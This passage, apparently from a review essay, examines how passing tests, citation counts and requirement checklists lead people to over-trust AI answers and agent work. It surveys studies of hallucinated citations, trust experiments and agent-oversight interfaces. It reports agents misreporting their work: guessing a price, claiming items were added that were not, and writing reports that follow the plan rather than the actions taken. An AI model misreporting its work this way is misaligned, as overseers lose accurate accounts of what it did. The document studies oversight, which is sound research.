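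Weak tests can pass code that gives wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task in which an agent had to fix how seaborn, a Python charting library, fits a curve to data with missing values. The test covered only data with values missing from both x and y, and it passed an incorrect fix. According to the same paper, tasks with inadequate tests inflated agents' measured performance on SWE-bench Verified by 2.3%. That is far smaller than the gap METR found, perhaps because maintainers also reject working code for its quality, and because extra tests reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

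Rejection is a poor measure of correctness outside such studies. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found an observable failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, and 33% had no visible explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejections and found that 22% were for problems in the code and 23% were because somebody had already proposed the same change. The most common reason was that reviewers had abandoned the request.

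Acceptance doesn't show that code is correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests in which the submitter's earlier contact with a project and ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. When they were merged, the ones that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest. These findings suggest that a fair number of faults get past both the checks and the maintainers with little sign. The ratio doesn't prove that agents are more careless, because agents and people may take on different kinds of work.

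### When the stakes are low

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend developers who rely on tests, describing such rules of thumb as necessary adaptations because agents work too fast and produce too much for anyone to read it all. On this view, developers should aim for a review that is good enough for the purpose. One interviewee was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration, but would presumably want more care with a payment system.

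Programmers who give passing code only a quick look are often right to do so. Suppose one in ten pieces of passing code hides a defect that a quick look would miss, and five more minutes of review would catch half of these. A programmer would then spend 100 extra minutes for each additional defect caught. That is too long for a script that somebody will run once and delete, since the author can fix it if it breaks, but well worth the time for code that bills thousands of customers.

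Low stakes may also explain some of the missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need much effort, which is reasonable in a laboratory. But saving effort doesn't explain the confidence ratings. The question was whether the code met all the requirements, and a programmer who knew they had only looked quickly should have answered with a 2 or a 3.

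## Citations in AI answers

A citation in an AI answer is weaker evidence of correctness than a passed check on an agent's code, because the check at least means the code has been run. Chatbots and AI search engines often answer a question in a few paragraphs with numbered links to web pages. The number of links is a completeness metric that readers can see at a glance, and it measures how much the system has cited. It does not show whether each linked page exists, whether the page supports the sentence beside it, whether the source is reliable, or whether the sentence is true.

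Whether a cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true are separate questions. A language model can invent a plausible web address, link to a real page that never mentions the claim, or accurately repeat a page that is wrong. It can also put a useless link beside a true sentence.

Researchers often measure separately whether cited sources exist, whether they are credible, and whether they support the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines whether AI systems cite web addresses that exist, which existing benchmarks for AI research tools do not check. In *Assessing Web Search*, Vykopal et al. (2026) scored the credibility of sources separately from whether those sources backed the answer. They gave four assistants 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the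 most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics.

Even when a link is attached to the claim it supports, it may be only weak evidence that the claim is true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports factuality scores for claims in ChatGPT's answers. Claims supported by their own citation scored 3.47, compared with 3.35 for claims supported only by a different citation in the same answer and 3.33 for claims based on a search result ChatGPT never cited.

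### Citation precision and recall

Two measures deal with the question of support. Liu, Zhang and Liang used them in a 2023 study of AI search engines, and in simplified form they are:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that need a citation

The denominator of recall depends on which sentences need a citation. A sentence like "Here are some things to consider" doesn't need one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation mistakes in AI research tools, uses a language model to identify the sentences that need no source and discards them. A stricter rule would change the score even if the answer stayed the same.

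Suppose someone asks an AI search engine about a city's tram line and gets four factual sentences with ten links.

| Sentence | Links | Links that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 1998. | 4 | 1 | yes |
| It is 12 kilometres long. | 3 | 0 | no |
| It carries 40,000 passengers a day. | 3 | 1 | yes |
| It has never had a fatal accident. | 0 | 0 | no |

An AI answer with ten links for four sentences can look thorough, with at least one link on three of the sentences, even when only two of the links support the sentences they're attached to. If those two links are on different sentences, citation precision is 20% (two of ten links) and recall is 50% (two of four sentences). An answer with one supporting link for each sentence would have only four links but score 100% on both.

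Neither score shows whether the answer is true. If the one link that supports the opening date leads to a fan site that has the year wrong, it still counts towards both precision and recall, because the site gives 1998, as the answer does. Conversely, the line may be 12 kilometres long even though none of the three links confirms it.

### How often citations support AI answers

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat and found that, on average, about 75% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and about 52% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Those versions are long out of date, and later figures for support are mostly higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that, on a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the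 claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. The same paper gives lower figures for DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, where the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks have different tasks and scoring, so the lower figures don't mean that citations got worse.

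The most recent figure is for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support from the sources.

Systems did much worse on a narrower task in March 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI tools excerpts from news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. The Columbia Journalism Review also reported that some tools fabricated links, and that paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. These results all predate the current models.

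A reader can judge an answer by its number of links only if answers with more links tend to be better. DeepTRACE, a 2025 audit of AI search engines and research agents, found that adding sources did not reliably improve accuracy or support, in a passage quoted by BroBible's *Study*. Some systems also listed sources they never cited in the answer. If these findings are typical, a long list of sources is about as common on poor answers as on good ones, so its diagnostic value is close to 1.

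### Invented references in a government report

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for an Australian government department on the automated penalties in the country's welfare system. The report cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. One was a book supposedly by a law professor at the same university, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee.

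The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. That may be right, because a false reference doesn't make a claim false. But it removes the stated reason for believing the claim, and readers have to wonder how carefully anyone checked the rest.

Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise the problem. A reader without that knowledge would have had to look up the references one by one. Nobody has measured whether the long reference list made officials less careful, so the case shows only that both a large firm and its client can miss invented references. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar problem at KPMG, another large firm. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, warned at the time that invented citations were becoming more common.

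### Do links make people trust an answer?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment, run in March and April 2024, on how several features of AI answers affect trust. Li and Aral preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. The 4,927 participants were broadly representative of US adults. Each read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, to queries such as whether gun control would lead to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score, from 1 to 7, was the average of these ratings, with bias reversed.

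Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups. Everyone saw the same answer text, and only the presentation differed. The table shows each group's difference from the group that saw plain AI answers.

| Presentation | People | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answer | 814 | baseline | baseline |
| Labelled as an ordinary search result | 842 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| With reference links | 785 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
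| With uncertain claims highlighted | 817 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With the share of users who found it helpful | 857 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | 812 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect is also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. In a check that repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments, Li and Aral found p-values of 0.03 for the effect of links on trust and 0.04 for their effect on sharing. Links therefore probably do raise trust slightly.

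Some answers in the links group contained a bad link. For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral prepared a second version of the answer, replacing one good link with a broken link (five queries) or a link to an irrelevant page (two queries). Trust was 0.02 points lower for the versions with a bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated.

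That wording is a little strong, since no group saw answers in which every link was bad. A participant who opened one link could well have found a proper source. The experiment does show that people didn't rate an answer noticeably lower when one of its links was bad.

The query about government policy to fight inflation is a more worrying example. Google's answer included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison of good and bad links because its original reference was already wrong. The source was a clue to the mistake, yet this was one of only three queries for which adding links significantly raised readers' trust on average. This is only one answer, so the evidence is limited.

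Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those without, and clicked about 0.3 more times. The click count includes every click on the page, but even if all the extra clicks were on links, participants would have opened only about one link for every three answers. They looked longest at the first answer, but a bad link there had no detectable effect on their trust in that answer.

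### Highlighting uncertain claims

Uncertainty highlighting is meant to help readers see which parts of an answer need checking. Li and Aral coloured claims by hand, using green for those with a valid reference and orange for those with conflicting evidence online. They told participants that orange meant Google had found different content or nothing relevant. Some answers showed both colours, and others showed only orange.

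Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange highlighting alone than with both colours. Across both versions, it averaged 0.16 points lower than for the plain answers. Li and Aral write that highlighting reduced trust in both versions, but if participants saw the two about equally often, these averages suggest that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and the two-colour version left it almost unchanged.

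The drop in trust may have been justified, because orange marked claims that other evidence contradicted. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is unknown whether they doubted the right sentences. They also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw the plain version. Li and Aral had removed the links from the highlighted answers, so participants had no sources to open.

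In the pilot study *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that people opened an answer's source 70% of the time when the answer began by admitting uncertainty and 30% of the time when it didn't. The study had only six participants, so the result does little more than justify a larger study.

### One citation or five, relevant or random

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of citations, whereas Li and Aral varied only whether answers had links. In March 2024, the researchers asked 303 people to type in ten questions of their own. ChatGPT's GPT-4 model answered each in up to three sentences, followed by zero, one or five citations depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

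The citations were either relevant or random. The researchers found the relevant ones by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer, so even these weren't the sources the model had used. The random ones came from other participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over it.

Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones by only 0.13.

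Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that the increase held even when citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. The standard error of the 0.13 increase is roughly 0.1, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because this analysis also treats repeated ratings by one person as independent.

The gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). In the rest, a random "[1]" looked the same as a relevant one. If only the checked answers had been rated lower, their ratings would have had to fall by almost three points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But the random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Most of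 the gap must therefore come from something else, quite possibly chance differences between the people in the two groups.

Trust still increased moderately when answers carried citations. The experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to irrelevant sources because so few participants looked at the sources.

### Do people lose trust by checking?

Participants in Ding and colleagues' study who checked a citation tended to rate the answer lower. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but checking may not have caused the lower ratings, because participants chose whether to check. Someone who asks about their home town and gets an odd reply may already doubt the answer, and that doubt could lead them both to check the source and to give a low rating.

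The researchers' own theory, which treats trust as the opposite of monitoring, is consistent with this. For example, a customer who watches a mechanic do a repair probably had doubts to begin with.

Ding and colleagues did not find a drop in ratings of the chatbot's later answers among people who had uncovered a random citation. Such a drop would be expected if checking itself damaged trust. Checking was also more common among men, liberals and people in cities, who may rate answers differently from others.

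The measure of checking is also crude. Among participants shown five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. Five citations may give people more to be curious about, but they are also easier to hover over by accident. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to require a randomly chosen group of participants to open a source before rating the answer.

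### Votes for answers with more citations

Votes collected for *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to contradict the finding that five citations were no better than one. Users of a public website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems side by side and voted for the better one. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

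Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21, so an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale would win about 55% of votes against an otherwise equal rival.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. The number of irrelevant citations was associated with winning almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The number of citations that contradicted their claim had no significant relationship with the votes.

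Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users, but stress that their analysis is only correlational. Users also preferred longer answers (a coefficient of 0.33), which have room for more claims and more citations of every kind. A system that searches more widely will usually cite more pages and may also write a better answer. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved more material and 57.6% when it retrieved less.

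Citations can't be the main thing that wins votes, because models that reason step by step did well while citing fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning. The votes also don't measure correctness. Many of the questions had no single right answer, and three experts who judged a sample of 100 contests agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

The kind of source also mattered slightly. For the same number of citations, users were more likely to prefer answers that cited social media or community sites and less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. This preference may be reasonable, since a long encyclopedia article may be a bad source for last night's football score.

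### Presence, number and the effort of reading

The two findings on the number of citations may both be right. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants shown five citations never saw an answer with one, and had no obvious way to tell whether five was a lot. On the voting site, users saw the two answers side by side. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that seeing options together can reverse people's preferences. He used two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

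The results could also differ for more ordinary reasons. The difference between one and five citations was 0.07 points, with a margin of error of at least 0.2 either way, so extra citations could still have a small benefit. Some or all of the advantage on the voting site may come from answer length or better searching. On the present evidence, having any citations probably raises trust a little. Adding more may help when people compare two answers, but no experiment has shown this.

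Older research on persuasion suggests when a number alone might sway people. In an experiment published in 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a compulsory final-year exam. When students believed the exam would start in ten years, after they had left, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When they believed it would affect them, additional strong arguments still helped, but additional weak ones did not, and if anything made students less favourable to the exam.

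By analogy, a reader who doesn't care much about a question may take a long row of citations as a sign of a good answer, while one with more at stake will look harder. Thinking harder is enough to expose a weak argument, but the reader has to open the page to tell whether "[3]" is a good source. None of the citation experiments varied how much the answer mattered to the participants, so this remains a guess about AI answers.

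### When sources help people reject wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, so higher trust alone doesn't demonstrate it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment from August 2024 that measured acceptance directly in 308 people. Participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, each after seeing a response from an AI system called "Theta". Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

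| Response | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

In the top row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When there was no explanation, sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points.

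However, when Theta was wrong, sources alone also raised people's average confidence by half a point, and 68% still accepted the wrong answer. The increase in trust that Li and Aral measured is therefore compatible with better decisions overall, but someone who accepts a wrong answer with sources may be harder to convince that it is wrong.

The benefit depended on good sources. The researchers found that every link was real and relevant and that the pages were generally accurate, so the pages linked under Theta's wrong answers would often contradict them. In the free-text comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links presumably wouldn't help and might do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

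An AI search engine often writes its answer from the pages it cites. If it copies an error from one of them, even a working, relevant link won't help, because a reader who opens it will find the error confirmed. Checking sources works best for catching mistakes the system made itself, such as misreading a page or inventing a claim.

People also have to open the sources. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer in only 37% of cases where they opened a source, compared with 24% where they had sources but didn't open any and about 20% where they had no sources. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so the difference may not be entirely due to what they read.

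People seem to open sources far less often outside the laboratory. Participants in the Theta experiment opened at least one source on 26% of the occasions when they could. In an earlier part of the same study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate was 64%. When the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, people clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to check. But if around one claim in nine lacks support, as in the 2026 analysis of the same product, readers who click that rarely will miss nearly all of the unsupported claims.

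Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation, because people opened them slightly less often when an explanation was present, though that difference might be due to chance. A system could also quote the relevant passage beside each claim. Quoted passages might also help when a summary of an AI agent's work cites steps in its record. Prominent sources or quoted passages would make it quicker to check whether a source supports a claim, but readers would still have to judge whether the source itself was right.

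## Requirement checklists for reviewing a web-browsing agent

A reader can check a citation by opening one page, but a web-browsing agent may search, filter and click through many pages before it answers, and a mistake on any of them can make the result wrong. The agent usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps, reasons and screenshots, but the trace is long and few people want to read all of it. To shorten the review, a designer can add a completeness metric in the form of a checklist that marks which of the user's requirements the agent has met.

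*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of this kind in the last of its three studies. Each study had twelve participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents. The agent worked in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for supervising web-browsing agents.

### What the trace shows

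A Magentic-UI user types a request, and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, text on one side of the screen shows the steps of the plan, each action, a short summary of each group of actions and finally an answer. The other side shows the live browser and a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as someone might when leaving the agent to work and coming back later. Many found the text repetitive and hard to return to, and they missed mistakes. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket was wrong, as were five of ten completed attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In the pizza failure, the participant believed the trace, which recorded that the agent had added three items, but the basket held only two.

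### The aquarium tickets

The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits a year. The sum is simple:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes for the family)

Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. An estimate $5 too high would make the saving $20 too high, even if every other price and the arithmetic were correct. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the correct answer.

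The request also left some details unspecified. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest price or weekend prices only. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can pay a different price. Two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't count such default choices as errors unless the participant had asked for something else, so ten out of twelve is a lenient count.

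The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family were residents, but on the aquarium's, where a buyer has to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed they weren't.

Better information would not have prevented every failure. One participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway.

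### Flowchart, citations or checklist

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand to use in place of the long trace, though the full trace was always available beside the summary. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The requirement checklist, which the paper calls a "specification", listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with each item ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

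Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also reply that there was too little information to tell.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirement checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

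The checklist had the best result, but the comparison is weak. Each design had its own three tasks, so the faults in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to spot. The difference could also be due to chance, since a gap at least as wide as 9 of 23 against 15 of 23 would occur about one time in seven if the designs were equally good (p ≈ 0.14, Fisher's exact test). The scoring also slightly favoured the citation summary, because "too little information" counted as a right response to both of its wrong answers but to only one of the two in each other design.

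The checklist was also the slowest. Participants using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some complained that the list took facts out of context. This may have helped them, because a summary that leaves out context gives people a reason to look further. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

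### Why people accepted wrong answers

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often defended it by saying the process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Another thought the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". Others pointed out that the answer came with evidence, including one who said that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

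An agent's sensible process is weak evidence that its answer is correct, because an agent can follow one and still fail. In the aquarium task, it could visit a ticket page, add up the prices, multiply by four and subtract the passes in the right order, but use a made-up price. A missing step is more informative. One participant correctly rejected a list of hikes recommended by people with children because the agent had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children. Similarly, low code coverage is more informative to a reviewer than high coverage.

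Experiments outside web browsing give some idea of how persuasive a visible process is. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to exam problems too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The 25 people who saw the model's reasoning trace judged 64.5% of the answers to be correct, compared with 57.3% for the 25 who saw only the answers.

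Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. Judging by these figures, a trace raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but acceptance of wrong answers only from about 53% to 55%. The conclusion fits a one-sided explanation better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers to about 58%. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, acceptance of wrong answers fell to about 47%.

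The kind of evidence people see also affects how much they rely on an AI's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied on the answers more when they had a model's explanation than when they had only the source document. When they had relevant paragraphs instead, they relied on the answers less.

### Green ticks, yellow question marks and red crosses

The third study put the checklist into a full interface. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Counts at the top showed how many requirements were in each group and how many assumptions the agent had made. Reviewers could click an icon beside an item to see the relevant screenshot or passage of the trace, with the important part highlighted.

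The researchers again placed the marks by hand. They followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent had recorded it as completed. The marks could therefore reveal a failure that the agent had recognised, such as a price it had looked for and not found, but not one it had mistaken for success.

Twelve new participants each reviewed eight answers, half of them wrong, four with a copy of the old interface and four with the new one. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

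| | Old interface | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

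The gain of four percentage points in accuracy is too small to mean much. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so none of the gain came from catching more errors. It came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the old interface.

When people were wrong, their average confidence rose by 1.18 points, from just below "moderately confident" to nearly "quite confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report an effect size of 0.85, which is the rise divided by the typical spread of the ratings, with a small-sample correction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing. The averages are based on 11 ratings for each interface, and some of those ratings must have come from the same people.

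If the effect is real, the checklist removes a signal that a team could use to decide which answers need a second look. With the old interface, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones (3.64 against 5.05), but with the checklist that gap disappeared.

The evidence that the checklist sped up error-finding is slightly weaker. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but the interval for that effect size (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. A time saving is plausible because participants praised the links and highlights, and one said they might have missed a detail without these aids.

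Participants often checked the parts of a task where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. This habit may be common. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of 16 participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand. Checking calculations would not reveal that a ticket price was an estimate.

### Were the green ticks to blame?

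Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say only that wrongly ticked requirements "might contribute" to the higher confidence, because they are so visible. One participant complained that a tick made the system look "100% confident". Another accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The new interface also added highlights, links, explanations and a written summary, and no group used it without the marks, so the study did not isolate their effect.

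In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found the same pattern without any tick marks. They built a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one example, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A reviewer could see the wrong location on the page, correct it and read the new result.

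Fourteen people used this tool and an ordinary interface with source links to check eight answers, half of them wrong. On tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without. They submitted the correct answer 82.1% of the time with the tool and 75.0% without. When the agent was wrong, those figures fell to 67.9% and 60.7%. It is unclear whether people were more accurate with either interface, because the study's estimate is compatible with the tool halving the odds of a correct answer or multiplying them by seven. Yet average confidence across all tasks was 6.05 out of 7 with the tool and 4.82 without, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

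People may have been more confident because they had better grounds for their answers. But Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct. Organised evidence alone may reassure people, in which case removing the green ticks would solve only part of the problem.

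### What a full set of green ticks can miss

Even if the aquarium answer came with a checklist on which every requirement was green, it could still be wrong for different reasons, each of which calls for a different kind of check.

| Problem | Aquarium example | How a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ticked item | "Found the daily price for a five-year-old" is green, but the agent guessed the price | Open the page the price should have come from |
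| Incomplete list | The user asked about four visits, but no item covers the number of visits | Compare the list with the original request |
| Requirement the user never stated | The family live in Washington and can buy residents' tickets | Think about what the agent couldn't have known |

The checklist's links help most when an item is wrongly ticked, provided the reviewer follows them. They don't help when the list omits a requirement, because a missing item has no link. A count such as "5 of 5 requirements met" also leaves the missing requirement out of its total.

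The list of assumptions was the design's best way of handling unstated requirements. Participants in both later studies praised it. In a task about dog genome files, one participant appreciated seeing that several breeds were available and that the agent had chosen the most common. Others grew suspicious when an answer listed few or no assumptions, which is sensible because most requests leave something unspecified.

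The third study may understate the value of showing assumptions. The researchers asked participants to imagine they had made the requests, so the agent could not make mistakes about their real families, budgets or home addresses. Several participants said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life.

Users don't settle some requirements until they see a result, so a list written before the work starts can't include them. In the first study, people added dishes after reading the menu, or asked for a different format once they had the list. One noticed that the agent had found five of the six relevant tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough".

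Requirements with words such as "all", "lowest" and "best" are also hard to check, because they depend on results the agent may not have seen. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already visible. Each recipe it returned could be a genuine tuna appetiser, so every fact on the page could be correct even though the search was incomplete. One participant in the third study was "sort of trusting" that the agent's search was complete, because they could check only individual facts.

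### Who places the ticks?

A finished product would need software to place the marks that the researchers placed by hand, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest using automated judges. The results in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) are a reason for caution. They used a language model to decide whether claims in coding agents' final reports matched the logged actions, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 29 of the 36 claims that they judged to be supported, but also 37 of the 63 that they judged to be unsupported. It was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to accept a supported claim as an unsupported one. These were cases that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and a stronger model might do better.

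The main part of their study compared what agents wrote about their work with the agents' actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. It analyzed logs, so it doesn't show how users reacted. The average final report referred to about one action in eleven, which is less bad than it sounds because a useful summary should leave most actions out. In the 96 browsing traces that Zhang and colleagues examined, only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer.

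The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore advise against using the plan as a checklist. A reviewer who compares such a report with the plan could find that they match precisely when the agent did something else.

### Approving a plan in advance

People can also check an agent's plan before it starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied did this, set limits in advance, and watched some agents as they worked. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such involvement helps people judge when to trust an agent. In the study, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, for six simulated errands such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could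 approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

Neither kind of involvement made people better at telling good plans from flawed ones. Between 75% and 97% of each group correctly trusted the three good plans, but only 3% to 27% correctly judged the other three. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of the requirements.

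Those low figures partly reflect a strict definition of a good plan. One flawed plan, for paying a credit card bill, still led to the correct result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. The currency errand is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both trades in one step, but the system could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 80% and 89% of people trusted it, and it never succeeded. The introductory tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but a person checking whether the plan mentioned both trades would have found them there.

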